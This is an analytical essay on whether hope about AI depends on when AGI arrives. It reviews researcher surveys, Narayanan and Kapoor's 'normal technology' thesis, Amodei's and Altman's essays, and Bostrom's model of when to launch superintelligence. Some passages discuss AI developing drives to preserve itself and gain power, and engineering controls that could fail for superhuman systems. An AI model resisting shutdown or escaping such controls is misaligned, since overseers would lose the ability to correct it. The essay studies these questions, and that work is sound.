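In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of the respondents, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". About six in ten would therefore have felt most hopeful if AI kept to its current speed or slowed down. They would probably not have welcomed news that AGI was coming sooner than they thought, though the other four in ten might have.

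In the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 suggests that opinion may have moved further towards caution since then, but the two surveys' questions are too different to measure a trend.

A much smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), is often relevant to arguments about optimism and timelines, but it uses the word "timelines" confusingly. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 who received the survey. Two-thirds were academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field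 examined which answers tended to occur together.

Participants' views fell into two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can simply switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expect it to develop drives to preserve itself and gain power, think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and know more about AI safety research. Only 21% of all participants had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

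Field found that people with the "tool" outlook preferred "shorter AGI timelines", but the question asked when people *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and those who never wanted it gave 1.8. This makes sense, because someone who trusts the off switch has less reason to wait. But the question didn't measure when either group expects AGI. Someone could want AGI as fast as possible because she thinks it is 50 years away and hopes to live long enough to benefit.

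One of the nine statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about," does involve an expected date, and 42% of participants agreed with it. These are the average ratings for three of the statements, by type of work:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
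| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Of the groups compared, safety researchers were the most confident in existing methods, so they probably expected AGI earliest, and they were also the most worried. But there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme, and people often go into safety research because they are already worried. The first statement also combines a forecast with an attitude. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away but worth worrying about now has to disagree with it, just like someone who expects AGI next year, so its correlation with other worries is partly due to its wording.

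### From groups to individuals

At face value, those of LEAP's three groups with earlier dates seem more hopeful. This table shows the date by which each group's median member gave AI a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success.

| Group | Eight-hour tasks | Expect a positive effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

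The three groups fall in the same order in both columns, but with only three groups, that could easily happen by chance. The groups also differ in much more than their timelines. Superforecasters, for example, have tended to be far less afraid of AI. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The superforecasters in LEAP could be more hopeful because they see less danger, regardless of their timelines.

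A more basic problem is that a pattern between groups can be the opposite of the pattern among the individuals in them. Here is an imaginary example with totals close to LEAP's.

| Group | Share expecting AGI early | Hopeful among those | Hopeful among the rest | Hopeful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| Public | 20% | 34% | 44% | 42% |

In both groups, people who expect AGI early are ten percentage points less likely to be hopeful than the rest of their group. Someone who saw only the second and last columns would conclude the opposite, because the experts are three times as likely to expect AGI early and a larger share of them are hopeful. The experts in this example are more hopeful for a reason unrelated to timelines, such as higher incomes or more practice with AI. The comparison of researchers who had studied in different regions, and the changes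 in ESPAI between 2016 and 2023, could mislead in the same way.

In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of respondents expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and the date as August 2026. That was before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the public's figure might be higher today. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030.

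Among both Anthropic staff and US workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar in the two groups. Because the link appears within each group, it can't be simply a result of differences between the groups. This finding is more useful than the gap between the two groups, which is weak evidence about hope.

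Published evidence from individuals links expecting more capable AI by 2030 with expecting at least one bad effect, but these people aren't necessarily pessimists. Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. According to the Korean summary, the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. At 17% a year, the economy would double in under five years. Someone might expect both the growth and the unemployment, and be hopeful or not depending on what she thinks governments will do with the money.

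To find out whether researchers who expect AGI early are more hopeful, one would run the same kind of analysis with a date and an overall judgement of AI's effects. The data for a first attempt already exist, since Grace and colleagues asked every participant in 2023 about HLMI's effects and put the answers online. With about 1,700 HLMI forecasts to set beside those answers, an analyst would have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A good analysis would need a few precautions:

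- Separate the people whom the team asked for years from those whom it asked for probabilities, because the wording affects the dates.
- Compare people who studied in the same region and work in the same sector.
- Look at the chances of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes one at a time, since early dates might go with both.
- Check whether the people with early dates disagree more among themselves, which an average would hide.

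Because of the way ESPAI worded its question, this would still only show whether people who expect HLMI early think it will turn out better. LEAP's eighth wave is a better match because panelists gave a date for AGI and judged AI's overall effect on the United States in the same survey. It has fewer participants, so it could detect only a stronger link. An analyst using LEAP would also need to include each person's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives at all, because someone who says "2035, if ever" doesn't really expect AGI in 2035.

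A correlation, even among individuals, wouldn't show which belief influences the other. A panel survey can help by asking the same people both questions again a year later. If hope has increased more among people who now expect AGI ten years sooner than among people whose estimates haven't changed, a fixed trait such as a cheerful temperament can't be the whole explanation. But few people change their minds by much. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's importance in both 2025 and 2026, perhaps 70 changed their rating by more than one level.

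An experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could show a random half of the participants good evidence that AGI is closer than they think, check that their estimates get earlier, and then compare how hopeful the two halves are. Field did something similar, having participants rate the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts, including a vivid scenario set in the near future. But the texts differed in much more than their dates, and only about 28 people read each one.

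ESPAI randomly varied the wording of its date question, and one group gave much earlier dates as a result. This created an accidental experiment on whether expected dates influence hopes. If that group was also more hopeful about HLMI, that would suggest that they do, provided its members answered the date question first. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against an influence, because the wording may have changed the dates people wrote down without changing what they believed.

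## Why are some technologists optimistic without expecting AGI soon?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for optimism that doesn't assume early AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform society as those did, over decades and through many separate decisions about how to use it.

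### Why adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to better lives into stages, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. That stage, invention, produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an assistant that writes code. Adoption happens when a person or firm starts using the product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through the economy. Their later work adds adaptation, the slowest stage, in which organisations redesign jobs, training and rules around the technology.

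Electricity is their main example. Factory owners who simply swapped steam power for electric power gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to hire and train workers differently.

The other stages have their own delays. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because companies couldn't let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Employees know many things that nobody has written down, so a model can't learn them by reading. And a product that does well in testing may fail in use. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already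 prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Even people who already have a better tool may not use it. In a guide to their ideas, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one came out.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concludes that people worry too much about how fast AI's abilities improve. It argues that benefits and harms both arise when people deploy AI, so its conclusion would hold even if invention sped up without limit. If so, someone could accept Demis Hassabis's date for AGI and still expect the economy to change slowly.

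Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, rejected six of their claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, starting with the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. The comparison with electricity is imperfect, because an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory or train the workers, but a capable enough AI might do some of that work itself. The speed of invention could then affect the speed of adoption.

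### Why people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they deny that a capable system must also be powerful, meaning able to change its environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable AI will gain power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that much power.

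Most of the methods they propose come from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before its release. Monitoring tools alert a person when it behaves oddly. Fail-safes return it to a safe state, and access controls limit it to the data and tools its job requires. They expect businesses to want such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They give the example of Waymo, a self-driving car company with a reputation for caution, which pulled ahead of its more aggressive rival Cruise after Cruise lost its licence.

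All this requires people to remain useful supervisors. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution never selected for accurate election forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from training and tools, including AI, more than from biology.

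That reply shows that people working with AI can keep improving, but not that they will keep contributing much. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If more kinds of work turn out to be like chess, a human supervisor would add little beyond the power to veto the AI's decisions.

They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they admit that market pressure might come too late to stop a company whose AI controlled nearly every consumer device.

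### How optimistic Narayanan and Kapoor are

Narayanan called himself "cautiously optimistic" in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He said this future was not guaranteed and would take policy and politics to bring about.

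Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptics". They say their expectations for AI's effect on work are towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan predicted that AI would do any task people can specify precisely enough. He thought people would keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as deciding what to do next, because handing it to AI would expose them to dangers they hadn't thought of.

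But they don't expect better AI to make life better automatically. AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, for instance, which creates work for lawyers without necessarily producing more justice. They think competition in law and science could absorb much of what AI adds to productivity, and they expect AI to have familiar downsides such as inequality. They describe this as the median outcome but give no probabilities. In the formula V = T + p × G, they expect T, the value of AI short of AGI, to be large, but only if institutions work to bring that about.

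O'Donovan and colleagues concluded from their survey that AI researchers also tend to see AI as normal technology. They based this on the researchers' most common worries, which were about how people would use AI. This is indirect evidence, since someone can worry about misinformation without believing that adoption takes decades. About half of the researchers also thought AGI was inevitable, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

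### Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-course company Coursera, has long called AI "the new electricity". In a 2025 talk at the start-up programme Y Combinator, he said that AGI was overhyped and that for a long time people would be able to do many things AI couldn't. He expected people who know how to use AI to become much more powerful. Much of his enthusiasm is about software, because AI lets a small team try out an idea in days and lets people who aren't engineers build things for themselves. Like Teppo Felin, he is hopeful about AI as a tool.

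At the start of 2026, Ng proposed a test for AGI in which a judge would give an AI several days of ordinary computer-based work and compare the results with a skilled person's. This test would be much easier to pass than Hassabis's, but Ng still didn't expect AI to pass it soon.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is hopeful about both present and future AI. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he predicted that AI would affect science and medicine far more than people imagine. He pointed out that it was already shortening MRI scans and helping cars brake before a collision. He also looked forward to a time when everyone would manage a staff of AI assistants, some of them smarter than the people they work for.

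His optimism therefore includes AGI, though he didn't expect it soon. Ng would be almost as optimistic if AGI never came. Both men were speaking before AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so they may have changed their timelines since.

### Doubting the method without doubting the date

LeCun is also one of the best-known critics of large language models as a route to AGI. Most respondents to the AAAI survey had similar doubts about scaling current approaches. But several prominent critics think a different route could work fairly soon.

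| Researcher | Preferred route | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video | Small-scale versions in three to five years from 2025; human-level AI in five to ten only if everything goes well |
| François Chollet | Program synthesis, in which AI writes a short program to solve each new problem | AGI in about five years, down from about ten |
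| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning from a system's own experience | A 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 |

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, expects AGI soon despite his low opinion of language models. His 2025 estimate puts it at about 2030, the same as Daniel Kokotajlo's. LeCun said it was almost certain that not everything would go well, and he has also said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Sutton's figure is harder to turn into a date, because people might understand intelligence years before anyone builds it.

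These three routes differ so much that the reasoning behind their schedules can't all be correct, unless AGI needs a combination of them. Meanwhile, language models have made progress on Chollet's own tests. GPT-6 Astra's score on the third version weakens the case for dismissing language models because of what they couldn't do in 2025, though it doesn't show that the model is an AGI.

Sutton's optimism also differs from Ng's. Sutton has argued that digital minds will eventually succeed humans and that people should see this as good. His optimism requires AGI at some point, but not necessarily soon.

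### Benefits that need no AGI

Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence that AI can help people without being general. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists with help from AI or by two radiologists without it.

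Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so chance could explain it. Earlier detection also doesn't always save a life, because some cancers would never have become dangerous. Still, the trial compared AI with usual care in real patients, which is the kind of test Epic's sepsis tool needed before hospitals used it.

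The trial also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption. The women were screened in 2021 and 2022, so by the time the full results came out, the AI was several years old. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists redundant. Narayanan reports that the number of radiologists has grown, even though they have adopted AI enthusiastically.

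The benefits could be larger in poorer countries, because the alternative there is often no specialist at all. Shaping AI gives the example of an AI aide that improves the skills of nurses and physician assistants, so that more patients get good care where there are too few doctors. The aide would have to be reliable and work in local languages, but it could fall far short of LEAP's definition of AGI.

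For the economy as a whole, the evidence is less direct. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it:

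gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain per hour

0.035 × 0.25 = 0.00875, or 0.875%

This estimate covers only the AI of 2024 and how much people used it then. The economist Tyler Cowen's forecast is larger. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, with "human bottlenecks" preventing anything faster. After 20 years, the economy would be about 10% larger than if it had grown at 2%.

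The two estimates are closer than they look. If the gain per hour stayed at 25%, people would have to use AI for about 41% of their working hours to raise output by 10%. That is a huge increase from 3.5%, but it doesn't require better models. If the gain per hour doubled, people would need to use AI for only half as many hours.

An extra 10% after 20 years may seem too little to be very optimistic about. Answers from Anthropic's staff implied annual growth of 17% by 2030, which would deliver as much in a single year. Most people also haven't noticed much benefit so far. Interconnects argues that AI's early benefits are too indirect for people to feel, and that the industry is in the first five years or so of a 50-year process.

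Cowen's half a point is still significant. US GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, and 10% of that is $3 trillion a year. Productivity figures also leave out much of what people value most, such as finding a cancer in time. Such gains are enough to make someone an outcome optimist if they outweigh the harms.

The gains that researchers have measured so far are not enough to justify stronger optimism. Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect AI to do far more than it does now, and they base this on the history of electricity and computers rather than on trials. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports a forecast of large benefits over several decades much better than one of large benefits by 2030.

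The date of AGI may matter little to a forecast like Cowen's. In 2025 he said OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI, and a year later he still expected only half a percentage point of extra growth.

### If strong AGI comes soon

The more difficult objection is that these optimists may be calm because they think AGI is far away. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed it in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article they wrote with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

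The *AI 2027* side conceded that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, or at least until shortly before. Until then, they expected that workers who lost one task to AI could probably switch to another, and that industries would adopt AI gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all, and their own framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

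Strong AGI would complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that their argument holds however fast AI's abilities improve. It would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no obvious work to move to. It would also be better at adapting, the stage that took factory owners 40 years. They reply that no company will produce strong AGI just by scaling up models in a laboratory. They think AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, and that this would limit how fast strong AGI could arrive.

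The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the date. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Their views on safety diverge at the same point. They all agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that nobody should let current AI control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think other forms of control can manage the danger. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

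Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on expecting strong AGI to arrive late. If they came to expect it by 2030, they wouldn't necessarily become pessimists, since they haven't said whether its effects would be good or bad. But they would lose their two main reasons for calm, that society will have decades to adapt and that people will be able to supervise AI. LeCun's calm is different, because he expects people to stay in charge even of AI that is smarter than they are.

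### How they have answered the advances of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people shouldn't doubt their thesis because of a new breakthrough or believe it because of disappointment with GPT-5. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan agreed with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy without getting any better, once people have spent a couple of decades removing the practical barriers.

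One of those barriers is reliability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most tests don't distinguish the two. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could give it only those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and would then complete ten in a row less than 3% of the time.

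He also argued that faster coding doesn't remove the need for software engineers. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result.

Narayanan took seriously the possibility that AI would soon build its own successors, but said he wasn't very worried about it. He expected such systems to improve most in ways a computer can check, such as speed. He also argued that superintelligence would face limits outside the laboratory. Even if an AI designs a new drug quickly, the drug may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients.

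The evidence since July is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which is based on two early case studies. The November results from METR and Epoch AI are consistent with that essay's claim, since models did worst on work that required judgement.

But Narayanan had said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. By the end of November, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and Claude had made a crucial suggestion in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These results partly fit his view of what AI would be good at, because mathematics is easy to check. He had presented his ideas about creativity as hypotheses, and they now look weaker.

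The proofs are also evidence against a prediction in the joint article, where both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. It is debatable whether the Navier-Stokes proof counts as independent discovery, given how much people contributed. But it came more than two years before that date, and even the side that expected faster progress had not expected it.

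These results weaken the argument about slow adoption less than the one about creativity, because a proof doesn't shorten a clinical trial or reorganise a hospital. But slow adoption addresses only some of people's fears. In an essay on AI risks, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that attackers can do harm with a technology before organisations adopt it. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, and complain that governments have been reluctant to do so. Their optimism about misuse depends on timely action by the same institutions whose slowness to change makes them optimistic about jobs.

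It is hard to say what would prove them wrong, since they don't count a laboratory breakthrough as evidence against their view. They have said that their whole thesis is more likely to be mistaken if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better one. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

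## How much do the hopes of those who expect AGI soon depend on the date?

Narayanan and Kapoor would lose their main reasons for calm if strong AGI came soon. The reverse question, for people who do expect it soon, is how much of what they hope for would remain if AGI arrived in 2058 instead of 2028.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are useful test cases for this question because each has written an essay about the good that very capable AI could do, and each expected such AI within a few years.

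### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei sets the question of timing aside near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. For the essay, he assumed it would come reasonably soon and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after that.

Besides being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, powerful AI as he defines it can work on its own for days or weeks, as a good employee would, and its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI has since proved famous theorems, one of the abilities he described, but in Epoch AI's tests it still fell short of a good employee.

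Amodei doesn't think that so much intelligence would transform the world in days. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he asks what would run short in the same way once intelligence was plentiful. He lists five limits:

- Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed, so experiments take time.
- Some data don't exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
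- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by designing laboratory experiments that replace slower ones on animals.

His argument about biology then has four steps:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
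2. These discoveries depend mainly on talent. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once.
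4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often, which would give people the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten.

Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty, and Narayanan allowed 10 to 15 years for them. Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year could be enough for other drugs that are as effective. The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because people catch COVID quickly and often. Researchers testing a drug against ageing might have to wait decades for results. Amodei recognises this problem and hopes for biological markers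 that would show early whether such a drug was working.

If he is right, the results would include treatments for nearly all natural infections, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Much of this is ordinary progress made faster. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and a century at that rate would cut them by 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), so he expects a somewhat larger fall than a hundred years of the current trend would bring.

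None of the four steps contains a date. Amodei says all this could happen within 7 to 12 years of his writing, but he presents that as the result of an aggressive timeline. The argument would be no stronger or weaker if powerful AI arrived in 2058.

In January 2026, Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs. He repeated that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further out. According to Quartz, he argued that the prize is so great that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. The essay ends with "We have no time to lose", which could be a call to deal with the risks quickly as much as to build quickly.

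### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, contains many more dates. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, which it has, and thought robots might do useful work in the physical world in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

He describes two loops that would bring this about. In one, AI speeds up research, including AI research, until people can perhaps do a decade's worth in a year. In the other, robots help build the factories and data centres that produce more robots and chips, and the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of the electricity it uses. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he thinks the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies that were never realistic before. He calls the change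 gentle because he expects people to get used to each advance before the next one.

Altman gives much less argument than Amodei. He doesn't estimate how long either loop would take, and he mentions the need for good governance only in parentheses. Both loops could start in 2055 as easily as in 2025, so his argument doesn't depend on the dates he predicts, but they are a large part of what makes the essay exciting. Without them, he would be promising that AI will make people much richer some day, once they have solved alignment and shared out access to the technology.

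Altman is also flexible about when the singularity begins. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes him saying in July that "We are now, like, in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be "hugely positive". By December he was saying humanity was on the eve of it. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity hadn't begun, because AI wasn't yet setting its own goals or able to sustain itself. Since Altman defines the singularity so loosely, his hopes can hardly depend on its exact date.

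### What a delay of 30 years would do

The two men's hopes would fare very differently if AGI were 30 years late.

| Hope | If powerful AI comes in 2058 instead of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Cures for people who fall ill after about 2070 | Survives |
| Abundant intelligence and energy in the long run | Survives |
| Cures for people who are old or seriously ill today | Mostly lost |
| Lives of 150 years or more for people alive today | Lost for the old, still possible for many of the young |
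| A much richer world in the 2030s | Lost, unless lesser AI can produce it |
| Profits on today's AI investments | Lost, unless lesser AI earns enough |
| AI that reliably does what people intend | Might improve |
| Wide access to AI, and support for people who lose their jobs | Might improve |

The greatest loss from delay would be lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 1.9 billion over 30 years. Powerful AI wouldn't save all of them, because some would die in accidents or wars and others before the cures were ready.

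Medicine would also keep improving in the meantime. If cancer death rates kept falling by 2% a year, they would be 45% lower after 30 years without any help from powerful AI. If weaker AI doubled the pace of biology, those 30 years would bring 60 years of progress, more than half of the century of progress Amodei describes. He would probably doubt that weaker AI could do this, because his argument is about AI that does a biologist's whole job, not AI as a tool for analysing data.

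Investors have less time than patients do. The chips that companies are buying today will be obsolete long before 2058, so if AGI arrived only then, sales of AI short of AGI would have to pay for them.

Whether a delay would make AI safer depends on how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) proposes that an AI lab should delay for a month if doing so removes more future danger than the lab's existing systems pose during that month. The paper also warns that a lab that waits will have more computing power when it resumes. After 30 years it would have vastly more, so AI might then improve much more abruptly than it does today, which could offset some of the benefit of the extra safety research.

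### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's paper quantifies this trade-off. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Should the launch fail, everyone dies. With a chance x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

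(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is more interesting when people can wait for the technology to become safer. The average number of years a person can then expect is

years lived while waiting + share of people still alive × chance of success × 1,400

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching now gives an average of 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 years. The best choice is to wait 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6% and 79% of people in the model are still alive. The average is then about 910 years. Waiting 30 years lowers the risk to 2.1%, but more than half of the people die before the launch, and the average is 668 years.

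The same calculation for someone who starts with a risk of 5% gives a very different picture.

| Risk at the start | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 years | 910 years | 668 years |
| 5% | 1,330 years | 1,095 years | 681 years |

Compared with launching now, someone who puts the risk at 50% loses only 32 expected years from a 30-year delay, while someone who puts it at 5% loses about 650. By this reasoning, the more confident someone is that superintelligence will go well, the more its date matters to them.

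The answer also depends on how fast the risk falls. If a 50% risk fell by only 1% a year, launching at once would be best in Bostrom's model, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. But for someone who values each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait would be 29 years. The discount shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring, while the danger of dying soon counts for almost as much as before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again. Nobody can measure most of these inputs, so the model is more useful for showing what a person's answer depends on than for choosing a launch year.

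The model also seems to exaggerate the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die each year, starting now. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The true rate is lower because so many people are young and will die decades from now. Over a 30-year wait, 4.3 billion of the people alive today would die under the model's assumption, compared with 1.9 billion at today's rate.

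Even if the true figure were 3 billion, a 30-year wait in the 50% case would give an average of about 890 years, more than launching now would give. With a death rate of 0.76%, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about 20 years instead of 9.4. This is a slight overestimate, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages. For someone who starts with a risk of 5%, launching at once is still best under the formula.

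Bostrom himself thinks safety research would go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system but haven't yet deployed it. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve. The risk falls by 48% over those 16 months, which would take nearly 13 years at 5% a year.

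These rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a short pause at the end could give developers much of the safety benefit of a long delay. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes.

### Future generations

All of these calculations count only people alive today. According to a note at the top of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom originally planned to include an analysis of existential risk but left it out because the text was already so long. In 2003, he had found that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

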